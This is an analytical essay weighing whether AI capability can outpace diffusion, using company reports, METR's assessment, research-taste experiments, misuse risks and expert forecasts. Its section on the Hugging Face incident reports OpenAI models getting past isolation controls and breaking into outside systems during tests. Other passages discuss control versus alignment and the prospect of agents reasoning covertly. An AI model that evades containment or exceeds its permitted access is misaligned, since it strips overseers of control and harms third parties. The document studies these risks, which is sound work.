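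Narayanan and Kapoor suggest why the upturn might disappoint. They argue that earlier technology has already sped up many of the tasks that AI does well, so those tasks are rarely the ones holding an organisation back. They add that competition can absorb the gains in law and science. If AI helps both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, the lawyers are more productive by one measure, but their clients are no better off. If they are right, weak productivity effects could persist long after diffusion is complete.

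The explanations predict different outcomes for individual firms. If the J-curve account is right, then even before national productivity rises, firms that retrained staff and reorganized work early should pull ahead of similar firms that did not. If the tools save little time, or if competition absorbs the savings, early investment should make little lasting difference. Tracking the same firms for several years would help show which explanation is right, and the Census Bureau now asks firms about training and workflow changes as well as AI use.

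## Whether AI capability can grow quickly inside companies before wide use

An AI company can use a new model as soon as training ends, without the approvals and reorganisation that slow other adopters. Most AI research consists of writing code, running experiments on computers and interpreting the results, so a model can contribute without operating a robot or treating patients. If AI systems learned to do nearly all of this work, capability could rise from human level to far above it inside a few companies while the rest of the economy barely changed.

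The decoupling reply to the argument from slow diffusion is that AI capability can grow quickly inside companies before AI is widely used. The AI Futures Project expects an intelligence explosion to happen inside AI companies, where it thinks worries about slow diffusion "lose most of their force". It cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has suggested that advanced AI may matter most because it can speed up AI research.

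On this view, slow diffusion would hide a takeoff without preventing it. Anyone watching hiring, productivity or chatbot use would see little sign of it, because the most capable models would be doing research on their developers' own servers.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this and reply that the model must still spread through society before it changes much. But how much warning people get depends on how capable AI is when it starts to spread. People adapted to electricity while motors were gradually improving. If a company released a model only after a takeoff, the first version most people used would be far more capable than anything they had adapted to.

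### Two separate questions

Sarma and colleagues separate the speed of takeoff from the speed of diffusion. They note that some researchers worry about a fast takeoff with slow diffusion because outsiders would see little until a company decided to deploy its models. Businesses could also transform the economy without any takeoff by quickly adopting a series of modest improvements.

People who expect a gradual takeoff usually think AI capability and wide use will grow together, with companies releasing each improvement and the world feeling its effects before the next big one. Those who expect a rapid takeoff think capability can grow quickly inside companies before the improvements are widely used. Sarma and colleagues describe a third view, that AI research will run short of hardware, data or theoretical insight. If so, a decade or more might pass between AI that can fully automate research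 and superintelligence.

To learn about takeoff, researchers have to examine how much AI research is done by AI and whether models are improving faster as a result, rather than how factories and offices use AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies might need more automation just to keep up their present pace. The most useful data, such as internal records of productivity and code changes, belong to companies whose researchers have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution.

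### What the companies report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. Results varied widely between kinds of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79 per cent of cases when monitoring training runs, but failed in 75 per cent when writing complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model. If a project needs both kinds of work, people still have to do much of the second, which limits how fast the whole project can go.

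Some OpenAI researchers used as much as $23,000 of computing power a day on coding agents. The company evidently thinks the agents are worth a lot, but the spending doesn't show how much the company gains from them.

OpenAI's earlier figures have similar limits. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that agents were doing more than three days of research work for every day a human researcher worked. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, and that OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of its success rates. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

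Three days of agent work will not triple progress if much of it goes into unneeded experiments. OpenAI's November report sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and counts lines of code changed and experiments run as outputs. A company could double both without improving its models any faster. A third output, OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, comes closer to measuring progress because it combines models' scores on many benchmarks.

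Code output can still be informative. Thomas Kwa of METR used Anthropic's figures to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that work, then even infinitely fast coding could only double their code output. A larger increase would mean that either AI has sped up the other work too, or staff are writing code they would once have thought not worth the effort.

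There is also evidence that companies have capabilities their customers cannot use, which is the simplest form of decoupling. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to control in internal tests. But a gap between internal and public models does not show that the internal ones contribute to research, and Axios's account does not measure how large the gap is.

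### Whether models are improving faster

The most direct outside evidence on this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their rate over the previous nineteen months, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, the company made about as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two.

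Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3.

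METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not carry over to messier work.

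Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the removals and added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

AI progress has sped up before for reasons other than recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI found that the capabilities of reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as those of other models, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. Around the time reasoning models appeared, companies also began to use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and more computing power when models answer questions. A faster trend is therefore weak evidence of recursive self-improvement unless someone can rule out new training methods devised by people as the cause.

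Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". A model meets it when capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a stock-market filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 2026 models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

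### What a doubling would mean for researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, and Cotra explains why. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the quality of the methods used to train it. Suppose each normally accounts for half of progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total:

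0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that one can partly replace the other, so that

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

To triple the rate of discovery without extra computing power, labour has to become nine times as productive. Cotra thinks methods could improve two to three times as fast, which would require labour to be four to nine times as productive. She raises her estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She compares a tenfold speed-up to a researcher living through ten days for every day outside, which is worth more than having ten colleagues who must coordinate. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

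Her equation sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) at one, which is also the most important assumption in MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast. The results change a great deal if experiments limit progress more than this implies. The table keeps the assumption that methods account for half of progress.

| Overall progress, compared with before | Speed-up in methods needed | Speed-up in labour if σ = 1 | Speed-up in labour if σ = 0.5 |
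|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 2 times | 3 | 9 | Impossible |

When σ is 0.5, adding labour can at most double the rate of discovery. If METR's central estimate is right and AI caused the acceleration, then either experiments constrain AI research less than a σ of 0.5 implies, or AI is getting more out of each experiment. If the true figure is 1.4, experiments could still be a tight bottleneck. METR's range of estimates is therefore consistent with quite different views of how far the loop can go.

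METR's trial with programmers showed how unreliable self-reported speed-ups can be, so the similarity between Cotra's figure of ten and the staff's twelve adds only a little support.

### Testing AI as a researcher

Experiments can show AI's contribution more clearly than company records can, because they give people and models the same problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested "experimental research taste", the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Its eight tasks included choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts.

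Jaffe and Sherburn had the model they were testing act as the researcher and describe each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, which was the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours, over at most five days. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. They kept only the best human attempt at each task for comparison.

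Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as these experts (margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37). If the best expert took 40 hours to reach a score, a researcher as efficient as the model would take about 17 hours to reach the same score. A run cost an average of $282 with the model and $9,123 with a person. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, then every three months.

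Relative to the experts' scores, the models' final scores doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. This rate may be slower than the three-month figure because progress slows towards the end of a run. When another ten hours would barely raise the score, a slightly better researcher can reach the same score much sooner. The three-month figure is therefore evidence that models waste less computing power, but not that the quality of their results doubles every three months.

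The models still had weaknesses. The best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. Most of the better submissions combined known techniques. The human submissions had no new components either, so the tasks may have rewarded good combinations of existing ideas.

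In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two AI papers that had not yet been published, gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

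The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' first ones, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

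AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, but this agent spent all its money in two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

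Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The research team, which included Kapoor and Narayanan, disclosed that some of its core members are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement is imminent. But the team also took steps that could have helped the agents, such as extending a deadline. The graders' objections were specific enough that bias seems unlikely to explain both rejections.

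### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ most clearly in how much of the research they left to the model. In *TasteVal*, the problem was already chosen, and a score showed within minutes whether an idea had worked. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what would count as a good answer, and they failed at this.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of the score directly by withholding it on four tasks, telling the model that its work would be scored but not how. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, either drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to see the score. Still, the result suggests that models do worse when they aren't told how their work will be measured.

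The experiments also measured models against different standards. *TasteVal* compared them with an expert who had 40 hours on one chip, while the papers that Kirgis and colleagues used had taken teams months. The experiments tested different generations of models, too. In *TasteVal*, Opus 4.8 was about 84% as efficient as the experts, well below Opus 5.5. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited what it could do in frontier AI research. Repeating the open-ended test with a newer model might resolve some of the disagreement.

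Models seem to do best when they can raise a score by adjusting or combining known methods, and worse when they have to decide which result would be worth having. Neither experiment shows whether they could invent a method if a task required it. One test would be to ask them to match a recent human invention they had not seen. Success would be measurable but would depend on a new idea.

### Whether open-ended research is a bottleneck

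Critics see this pattern as a reason to doubt forecasts of explosive progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They argue that most tests of recursive self-improvement measure only performance on easily checked tasks. They plan to repeat their own tests regularly, partly to get early warning if they are wrong.

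How much this matters depends on how AI companies make progress. If better models come mainly from thousands of small, measurable improvements, then agents that are good at making those improvements could drive a takeoff without writing a good paper. But if progress depends on occasional new ideas, the agents will soon run out of ways to use the old ones. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

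Partial automation may also be enough to speed up progress for a while. Human researchers could choose the questions and recognise dead ends, and agents could do the rest. The number of good questions people could ask and results they could judge would then limit progress, but progress might still be several times faster than before.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason why more research might not produce more progress. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but researchers concentrate on popular ideas, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. They cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. AI agents that quickly produce variations on known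 methods could make this worse. The AI Futures Project agrees that conformity is a possible risk but notes that AI research has been moving very fast despite it.

### Computing power and harder problems

A large training run takes a long time no matter how clever its designer is, and companies cannot test every idea with one. Small experiments are quicker, but their results can be misleading because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. *TasteVal* used one chip at a time, so its results may not apply to experiments that need thousands of chips.

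Better judgement can partly make up for scarce computing power. If an AI researcher reaches the same result with half the experiments, the company has in effect doubled its chips for that work. Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the results of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Models had closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the best possible prediction. On the current trend, they would not close 90 per cent of it until around 2030. Making Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments raised its estimated efficiency by a factor of 1.38, though the margin of error included no improvement.

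For the loop to accelerate progress, research speed also has to grow faster than research difficulty. Suppose each doubling of capability makes AI research 1.5 times as fast, and each doubling takes 1.3 times as much work as the one before. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 10.4 and 9 months, so progress accelerates. If each doubling instead takes 1.7 times as much work, the next two take about 13.6 and 15.4 months, so progress slows even though AI keeps making research faster.

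These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones well. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but it based this judgement partly on evidence that outsiders can't see. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Jaffe and Sherburn made a similar calculation by putting their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that improvements in research taste alone could sustain a runaway acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation too, because it assumes that taste improves as quickly in real frontier research as on their small tasks. Both calculations project trends that are about a year old,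 so a modest slowdown in 2027 would change the results a lot.

### Whether companies can afford to keep AI to themselves

AI companies also need money, and most of it might have to come from customers. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that most of AI's value will come from automating work throughout the economy, and much less from automating research. If they are right, a company that kept its best models for its own researchers would give up most of its potential income. That would make it harder to pay for the chips those researchers need, especially if a competitor was selling similar models.

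Companies' need for revenue is a good reason to expect them to keep selling AI, but a weaker reason to expect capability and wide use to rise together, because a company can sell one model while its researchers use a better one. Investors who expect future sales can also pay for chips in advance. The need for revenue would constrain a ten-year takeoff much more than a six-month one, which might be over before the company next had to raise money.

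A model can go on sale well before it has diffused. A company under commercial pressure might release every model within weeks of finishing it, so the public would know roughly what AI could do, while customers still took years to reorganise around it. Outsiders would then be more likely to notice a takeoff, but the company could still use each new model for research as soon as it was ready.

Companies may also need to learn from how people use their models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that products improve through trial and error in real settings, as self-driving cars did. A company cannot learn on its own servers how a model will fail in a hospital or a courtroom. For AI research, though, the users are the company's own staff, and every task they assign, correct or abandon provides an example of the work the company wants to automate.

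Rapid capability growth without wide use is therefore most plausible in the skills that AI research requires. Companies might build systems far better than people at improving AI that had learned little about nursing or running a factory. Economists' forecasts of slow growth would then hold for a time, while companies kept getting better at building more capable systems. How long this lasted would depend on whether these systems could also learn other jobs quickly, without the years of practical experience that earlier products needed.

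## Harms that do not need wide adoption

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy. He wrote that three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, American growth was average and unemployment was still below 5 per cent. He called their essay one of the wisest things he had read about AI, but asked what would follow if it was wrong. He contrasted AI with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses.

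Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. According to their summary, he fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in many fields, starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons, because models develop abilities that even their makers did not expect. He thinks this could justify governments stopping companies from selling some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that slow diffusion supports their forecast about jobs, while their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability (the offence-defence balance). They grant that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

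That concession considerably narrows the objection to fast-takeoff research. Evidence about electric motors or hours of chatbot use cannot show that AI-assisted attacks will arrive slowly. Anyone who calls research on such attacks misdirected has to show that defenders will keep up, and defenders may fare differently in computer networks than in biology.

### What AI changes in a cyberattack

An attack on a company might begin with a fraudulent email. The attacker has to choose an employee, learn about them, write a convincing message and then use whatever access it brings. AI can shorten all of these steps. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, adds that AI agents have begun to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. In February 2026, an attacker used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack, which someone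 with so little skill could not usually do. The attacker reportedly got into several devices that lacked basic protections, so ordinary precautions might well have stopped the attack.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI models cannot be the main safeguard, using fraudulent email as their example. No step in the attack is malicious in itself, and a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. They would rely instead on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work whoever wrote the message.

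Attackers have bottlenecks too. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that fear of retaliation may limit some of them more than lack of capacity does, so faster tools might not lead to many more successful attacks. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that a skilled, well-funded team could already break into any organisation it chose, which leaves less for AI to add.

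The record so far is fairly reassuring. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* notes that the global catastrophes predicted in earlier warnings of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" have not happened. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. However, three months is a short test, and fear of retaliation probably restrains governments and established gangs more than anonymous beginners.

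### Who adopts faster, attackers or defenders

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that automatically searches other programs for flaws. Such tools have far outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. They came to be used mainly for defense because defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. Saxe adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software before releasing it.

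Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early internet worms, programs that spread themselves from machine to machine, caused billions of dollars in damage and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers to gain more this time. Martin reports his argument that automated tools suit attack because success is easy to measure: the break-in either works or doesn't. Success in defence is often harder to define. A mistaken fix can also shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

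If he is right, attackers could have an advantage even when both sides use the same model. Tests of AI as a researcher are consistent with his view, since models did worse without a clear score.

Slow diffusion weakens defences against these harms. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with poor defences. Ellis's *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated the other software on it. Ellis writes that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a review board or next year's budget. AI is also helping researchers find more flaws, which is good for defenders but can add to their work. THE Journal's *Researchers Find AI Is Accelerating Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) reports a warning from the security company ThreatDown that IT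 teams could fall behind on the resulting updates.

Suppose 10,000 organisations use a program with a known flaw. Nine in ten install the fix after a week, and the rest take a year. The average delay is only about six weeks, but for most of the year an attacker who can try every organisation automatically still has 1,000 targets. The damage depends on the fastest attackers and the slowest defenders, which average adoption rates don't describe. A hospital that is slow to adopt new technology may protect patients from a faulty diagnostic tool but also leave their records on an obsolete computer that is easier to attack.

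Scholars have debated for decades whether cyberspace favours attack, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that they lean towards yes. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* expects AI to help attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. Even on that forecast, how long the danger lasted would depend on how quickly the slowest organisations improved their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan think openly available models are only months behind the best ones, while a school district might take years to replace its computers.

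Kapoor and Narayanan have themselves become more worried. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they call it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance and say there is already enough evidence to justify urgent action.

### Biological misuse

An attack with a biological weapon involves more physical work. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may make some information easier to obtain. But an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, which comes mostly from hands-on experience. Kapoor and Narayanan would put defences at those steps, by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

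Jones's argument about weak links needs a qualification. An attacker may have to break only one link in the economy, but the attack is itself a chain of steps that must all work. Suppose a plan has four hard steps and a beginner has a one-in-ten chance of managing each, so that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If AI guaranteed success at one step, the rate would rise to one in 1,000. The other three steps would still stop almost everyone, but each attempt would be ten times as likely to succeed, and more people might try.

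Those numbers are invented and apply to a beginner. Someone who already works in a well-equipped laboratory starts with fewer obstacles, so the physical steps offer less protection against a trained insider or a government.

Defenders have one advantage in biology that they lack in computing. Far fewer companies make DNA to order than run computer networks, so a screening rule could reach all of them fairly quickly. But an attacker can go to any supplier that doesn't screen its orders, so protection would depend on how fast governments pass and enforce such rules. Kapoor and Narayanan are themselves pessimistic about the American government's ability to do this kind of work.

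### Governments and armed forces

Misuse by outsiders is part of the problem, but so is use by powerful institutions. The AI Futures Project says most of its case for AI's importance depends on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Governments and armed forces already have legal authority and weapons, so a few officials who rely on AI could affect millions of people who have never used it.

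The group's example is the tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025. Several news outlets reported that AI might have determined the rates, because the strange formula behind them matched what four popular models recommended. The government denied this but would not say who had done the calculation. Nobody has shown that AI was responsible, but a staff member could have obtained the formula in one short session, which would hardly register in a survey of working hours.

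In 2025 the AI Futures Project also cited a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in US Defense Department contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Both figures are now over a year old. The survey figure does not show what the employees used AI for, and a contract is stronger evidence that a department intends to use AI than that it does use it.

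Newer evidence is also mostly about intentions. Computer Weekly reports that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has drawn up a plan called Cyber Shield to build AI agents into national cyber defence. The agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon, whose agency is part of GCHQ, says that such agents are not yet reliable.

The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. This refusal is good evidence that the government wants to use AI without limits, but it does not show how much commanders already rely on it.

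Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay excluded military AI from its analysis, so it does not answer the military part of this argument. They argued that countries have no obvious reason to race each other into unsafe uses of AI, since accidents mostly hurt the country that has them. They compared AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, produced no arms race. That reasoning may hold for hospitals and power stations, but it does not extend to armies, which might accept accidents at home for an advantage over a rival. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were naming military AI among the specific risks that call for investment in defences.

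### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 several OpenAI models, chiefly one kept for internal research, got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet during security tests. According to the report, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and takes it as evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as the first publicly known attack that an autonomous AI system designed and carried out.

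Kapoor and Narayanan report that AI safety researchers have mostly seen the incident as an alignment failure and expect worse ones as agents learn to reason covertly. Security professionals have mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. Johnson (2026) similarly reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that experts think established security measures and policy choices can largely control the risks. Over the same summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, and Martin writes that most of the cases across the four companies involved basic methods. This supports the security professionals' diagnosis, but it is still concerning that several leading companies had such failures.

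Kapoor and Narayanan side mainly with the security professionals. They think known methods of control would have prevented the incident, and that companies would do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. But they don't think control is a solved problem, and they expect it to keep pace with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in it. They also think the incident supports their view that dangers emerge gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done.

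The incident also bears on the first premise of the argument from slow diffusion, that AI's risks arise much more from deployment than from development. A model that OpenAI had not released affected another company's systems during a test. This shows that a model can harm outsiders before its release, although the harm was too limited to show that an unreleased model could cause a catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

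Others object to the terms of the discussion. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that calling agents "rogue" draws investigators away from management's decisions and could help the company defend itself. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) makes a similar complaint about humanlike metaphors. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that companies should be liable for what their agents do. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful, but even careful companies might not be able to control much more capable systems.

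The AI Futures Project had already answered that question in 2025. It accepts that control is useful while AI is close to human level, but thinks ordinary security works only because defenders know who is on their side and most attackers have limited resources. A spy agency needs more than good passwords because it must also make sure that its own staff are not working for the enemy. The group thinks superintelligent AI would pose the spy agency's kind of problem, so it puts alignment first. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that known methods would have stopped the agents in July, the incident belongs to the period in which both sides expect control to work, and it is weak evidence about what would happen later.

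## Forecasts, expert surveys and how predictions have fared

The best-known survey of AI researchers appears to show that they expect a gap of about seventy years between AI's capability and its effects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), published in a journal in 2025, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that labour would be fully automated by 2116.

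In the summary of their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues mistake the difference for a forecast of diffusion, describing full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". They say they had to correct drafts in which language models conflated distinct concepts, but the published version contains this conflation.

Both survey questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". An occupation counted as fully automatable once someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people, even if no employer ever bought them.

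The two questions are therefore nearly equivalent. Surgery consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better than people would also be better surgeons. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much, but they suggest several possibilities. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to do the same for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. That may have brought hard cases to mind. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Others may have ignored the instruction and forecast adoption. If so, part of the gap reflects diffusion, but nobody knows how much.

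The answers also depended on the format of the question. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first format produced a 50% chance within 17 years and the second a 50% chance within 34 years. The survey is better evidence that researchers were changing their minds than of when the milestones will arrive, since a similar survey a year earlier had produced dates of 2060 and 2164.

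### What a panel of experts expects

It is clearer to ask about capability and use separately. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-wrote, reports the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys of 339 experts. The institute studies how well people predict events.

The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024. Asked for a share that they thought had a 75 per cent chance of being exceeded, the median expert said 9 per cent. The experts may have aimed low because the survey showed them an older starting estimate of 2 per cent. Either share would be a large increase, but neither measures how far firms will have reorganised work around AI.

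Murphy and colleagues found that the panel's forecasts differed only slightly between professions but widely between individuals, which doesn't fit the common picture of computer scientists arguing with economists. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than a tenth.

The experts estimated that 23 per cent of the panel would, in 2030, describe progress by then as "rapid". The Institute first reported this widely repeated result as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, but corrected its wording after readers objected, according to a discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). These are different estimates, because someone who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

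When the panel answered new questions in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, and expected this around 2050 if it happened (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The definition required a commercial system that beat nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

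Experts also gave a 35 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect in the long run. They gave another 35 per cent chance to a greater impact, comparable to that of agriculture or even the rise of humans. An official who planned only for an impact like electricity's would ignore an outcome these experts consider just as likely.

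### Growth if AI progress is rapid

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful survey for this dispute because it asked people to forecast the economy on the assumption that AI had become very capable. It described three levels of capability that AI might reach by 2030 and told respondents that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay AI's use. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

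The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance on average, compared with 47 per cent for moderate progress and 39 per cent for slow. The table shows the median forecasts of annual American economic growth in the five years to 2050.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
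| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The median economist expected that two decades after AI had surpassed people at most work, the economy would be growing only about a percentage point faster. Even so, American output in 2050 would be 25 per cent larger than on the economists' overall forecast, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 to 55 per cent, with AI responsible for around half of the fall, or 10 million jobs.

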